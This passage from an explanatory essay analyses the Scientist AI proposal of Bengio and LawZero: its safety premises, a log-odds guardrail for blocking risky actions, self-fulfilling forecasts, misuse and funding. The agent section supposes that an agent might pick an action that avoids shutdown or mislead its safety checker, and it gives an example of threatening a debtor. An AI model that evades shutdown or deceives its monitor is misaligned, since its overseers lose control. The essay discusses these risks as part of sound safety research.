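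The paper labels its proved results and its informal claims separately, which makes it possible to see what the argument for safety rests on.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's framework |
| If training raises the dangerous share in every band by a factor of at most C_bad, the bound holds | Proved |
| C_bad is small | Assumed, with an informal argument from consequence-invariance |
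| R_shell is small | Argued from geometry, but not established for any specific harm |
| Developers can make a practical training method consequence-invariant | Set as a requirement, and hard to check from behaviour |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind its guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |
| The prior and the data have no built-in slant towards a harmful outcome | Assumed |

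The proved results are the easier ones. They show that safety would follow if the other premises held, but most of those premises concern real networks that nobody has yet trained. Removing the reward for steering eliminates one of the best-understood ways AI systems acquire goals, which is a real advantage over reinforcement learning. The remaining risk is unknown, and a figure such as 10^-200 shouldn't be taken as an estimate of it.

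### Evidence from existing models

Some earlier evidence suggests at least a tension between predicting and acting. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied two families of open language models, Llama 2 and OLMo. They compared the base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with AI assistants. The versions trained to act predicted consistently worse than their base models, even on the assistant conversations. Further training of both kinds of model on the same texts didn't close the gap.

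The researchers then drew 100 answers from each model to each of 80 prompts. The models trained on feedback tended to follow a hidden outline, with the same phrases appearing in the same order across answers. On average, a quarter of their answers to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. When they continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental, because a system has to make its own future behaviour predictable to act coherently over many steps, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in what people might write. They propose combining a predictor with a separate agent, which is close to what LawZero intends.

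The study supports keeping prediction and action separate, but it doesn't show that predictors have no goals. It found that training a model to act made it a worse predictor, but it didn't test the base models for goals. Those models may have picked up human goals by imitating human text. The study also covered only a few models, which are now old, and one method of turning them into agents. The training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points.

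Bengio and colleagues outline a more direct test of their argument. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would mean that R_shell is not small, but it could still be large if they found none, because the search might have missed them. Researchers could also check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of the gradients (the corrections it makes to the network), helps distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. If it did, training might be favouring the dangerous ones by accident, and C_bad could be large.

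## Is such a system still safe once people use its predictions?

A psychologist who assesses a violent prisoner estimates the risk of releasing him, and a parole board decides how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, in LawZero's guardrail, the predictor estimates the risk of an action, and people set the threshold for blocking it.

Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of harm if the action goes ahead with the probability if nothing is done. They convert each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The guardrail blocks the action if

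log-odds(harm | action) − log-odds(harm | no action) ≥ α

where α is the threshold. Suppose an agent proposes to email customer records to an outside contractor. The predictor puts the probability of a serious privacy breach at 2 per cent if the agent sends the email and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the excess is 3.0, and a threshold of 2 would block the email.

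An increase of 2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever they were to begin with. The rule therefore responds to relative increases in risk, which can give odd results:

| Probability of harm if nothing is done | Probability of harm if the action goes ahead | Excess log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3.0 | Blocked |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 | Allowed |
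| 30% | 60% | 1.3 | Allowed |

The last action adds 30 percentage points of risk and passes, while the first adds 1.9 points and doesn't. A threshold of 1 would stop both, but it would also stop an action that raised a risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

Small increases can also add up. If ten actions each added 0.5 to the log-odds, all of them would be allowed under a threshold of 2, but together they would raise a risk of 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk of a deployment and suggest dividing it among individual decisions. They also assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice. That is wrong for a system that controls a ventilator, so its designers would have to specify another safe default.

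It is less clear who should set the threshold. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society decides how much risk to accept for each kind of harm. In the July paper, the designer specifies both the harm and the thresholds. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article about LawZero, says the goal is to give control to the people who use and deploy AI. These groups have different interests. For instance, a company that sells an agent loses business whenever the guardrail blocks something harmless.

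Defining the harm is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because people can write it in ordinary language and the predictor can consider several readings of it. If an action looks dangerous under one plausible reading, the estimated risk rises and the guardrail is more likely to block it.

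### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled an earlier criticism of the plan, which was that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list the possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed.

Suppose a creditor wants a debtor to pay within a week and uses a program that sends whichever message a predictor gives the highest chance of success. The predictor gives a polite reminder a 30 per cent chance, an offer of instalments 45 per cent, and a threat to tell the debtor's employer 70 per cent. Even if all three figures are accurate and the predictor isn't designed to collect the money, the program sends the threat, using the kind of knowledge Bengio's psychologist has to act as the psychopath would.

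Bengio accepts that a predictor can be turned into an agent, and he now plans to build one this way. He told 80,000 Hours that his communication on this point "could have been better", because he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals while people wanted agents. His agent would estimate how likely each action is to both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a safety goal. In the debt example, it would reject the threat as unsafe and offer instalments. A more capable agent might mislead its checker, so Bengio wants one network to choose actions and check them, with both jobs trained together.

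This is a change in Bengio's emphasis more than in his views. He already suggested in *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post, that the approach might provide safety guarantees for an AI that acts in the world, if people really needed one. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, Goldman (2026) described more capable systems built on an honest core. However, the abstract of Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, still presents non-agentic monitors and doesn't mention an agentic version.

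The safety argument changes, however, because the complete system now has goals, though people have chosen them and written them down. If asked which action is most likely to succeed, an honest predictor might correctly identify one that avoids shutdown. The guardrail would then have to detect the danger and block the action. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harm do include people losing the ability to inspect or shut down the system.

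Bengio says the world wants agents, and in April 2026 he said that similar mathematics would give an agent built on the predictor the same kind of guarantee as the predictor itself. The paper that followed in July covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

### Predictions that change what they predict

If a psychologist reports that a patient is likely to become violent, the patient may lose his job and friends, which may make violence more likely. Bengio and colleagues list this problem among the objections to their proposal. Their training rules are meant to stop the predictor from learning to exploit such effects, but even a completely honest predictor's forecast can do harm once it is released.

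For example, suppose the man has a 20 per cent chance of becoming violent if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast add 5 points to the risk. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 40 per cent. Publishing it doubles the risk, but the excess log-odds are only about 1.0, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would release the forecast.

Some questions have more than one self-fulfilling answer. Bengio's example is an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. Withholding the forecast seems the only neutral course, because any criterion for picking a winner is a political choice. That includes choosing the safer forecast, as the software would for the bank that might fail.

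Other forecasts become wrong because they are published. Suppose a man's risk is 70 per cent without help and 10 per cent with it, and he gets help only if the published forecast is above 50 per cent. No published forecast can then match his actual risk. Bengio and colleagues would let the software release the forecast that comes closest, which here is 50 per cent, just too low to get him help. Their rules also allow the software to choose by predicted harm, which would favour a forecast of, say, 60 per cent. The man would then get help, but the software would be publishing 60 per cent while calculating his risk as 10 per cent. Bengio and colleagues generally treat safety and honesty as going together, but the two conflict in this case.

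### Misuse

*Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people with poor ethics can still do a great deal of harm with an AI that has no goals. Its author leans towards thinking that AI agents would be better on balance. Applied to the psychologist comparison, the worry is that a system that understands how swindlers win people's trust could tell a swindler which approach would work best on a particular victim.

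Bengio doesn't dispute that people could misuse an honest predictor. The July paper excludes deliberate misuse from its guarantee, and he told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee concerns only what the AI might do "of its own accord". The guardrail would reject some harmful requests, such as a question about how to build a bomb. But it is part of the software around the predictor, so anyone who controls a copy could remove it without any retraining. Bengio also pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could tell the system to fend for itself.

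Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the accident. His remedies are political, including a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. He told Goldman that LawZero's board would help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, so that it doesn't become "a tool of domination". The board can control what LawZero releases, but not how other organisations use the published method.

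### Learning causes without acting

Wiblin also raised an old worry that AI systems that only answer questions will be less intelligent than agents because they can't run experiments. Observation alone often doesn't show what caused something. If people who see a psychologist are more distressed than people who don't, the therapy may be upsetting them, or distress may have led them to seek it. A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by assigning people to therapy at random, which requires acting on the world.

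Bengio's reply separates making the best prediction from existing data from deciding what data to collect next. For the first task, the predictor doesn't have to act itself, because it can learn from records of what other people and machines did and what happened afterwards. Those records can include randomised trials. For the second, he would use the predictor to calculate the expected information gain of each possible experiment:

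expected information gain = H(theories) − expected H(theories | result)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories of a man's violence are equally likely: he attacks when he feels insulted, or he attacks when he expects to profit. Insulting him provokes violence with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. A cautious interview produces a telling answer with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second, so the expected gain is only 0.03 bits.

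The insult is by far the more informative experiment, but a guardrail should block it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is easy to combine the search for information with a safety check. That may be true, but the check can rule out the most informative experiments. Human researchers face the same restriction, so it is not unique to Scientist AI, although it could put Scientist AI at a disadvantage against a less careful competitor.

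Bengio acknowledged that choosing and running experiments is also agentic work, so his answer to this objection depends partly on the agentic version. Without that version, the predictor could still recommend experiments for people to run, but progress would be slower.

### Cost, timing and adoption

Wiblin reported in the written introduction to the interview that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as a conventional model of the same size, since it would use the same kinds of network and much the same data. Wiblin estimated that using a separate Scientist AI of equal ability as a monitor would roughly double a company's computing cost, because the company would have to pay for two models. Bengio agreed, though he also thinks a guardrail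 could need less computing because predicting harm is a narrower job.

The agentic version would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models. Bengio said that training a full-scale system from scratch would cost billions and that his nonprofit, LawZero, couldn't do it alone. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. Two months earlier, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero and that the nonprofit planned to grow to more than 200 staff.

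In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. This should be enough for the small models and fine-tuning experiments that LawZero has planned, but not for a full-scale system.

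The schedule is tight too. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the agentic version might take years rather than months. He responds to the concern that the work will come too late by proposing to release something useful at every stage. An early guardrail might not meet the conditions of the mathematical argument, but it could reduce some risks and gain time for a better version. He also argues that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches, though no particular one is assured of success. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make the research more likely to finish in time.

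Bengio also claimed that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then presumably already be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand the method, whose mathematics he had not yet published, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. The July paper has removed the first obstacle by publishing the mathematics, but the competition remains.

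Canada and Germany are paying for the research, but that does not mean they will adopt the system. Be Giant gives Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of models that the guardrail would monitor, but does not report that either company has agreed to use it. LawZero plans to persuade companies with a successful demonstration. However, in an October 2026 essay for the news site Transformer headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Bengio called on their employees to join the fight for a safer future. If many follow his advice, the companies will lose some of the people most likely to argue for using Scientist AI.
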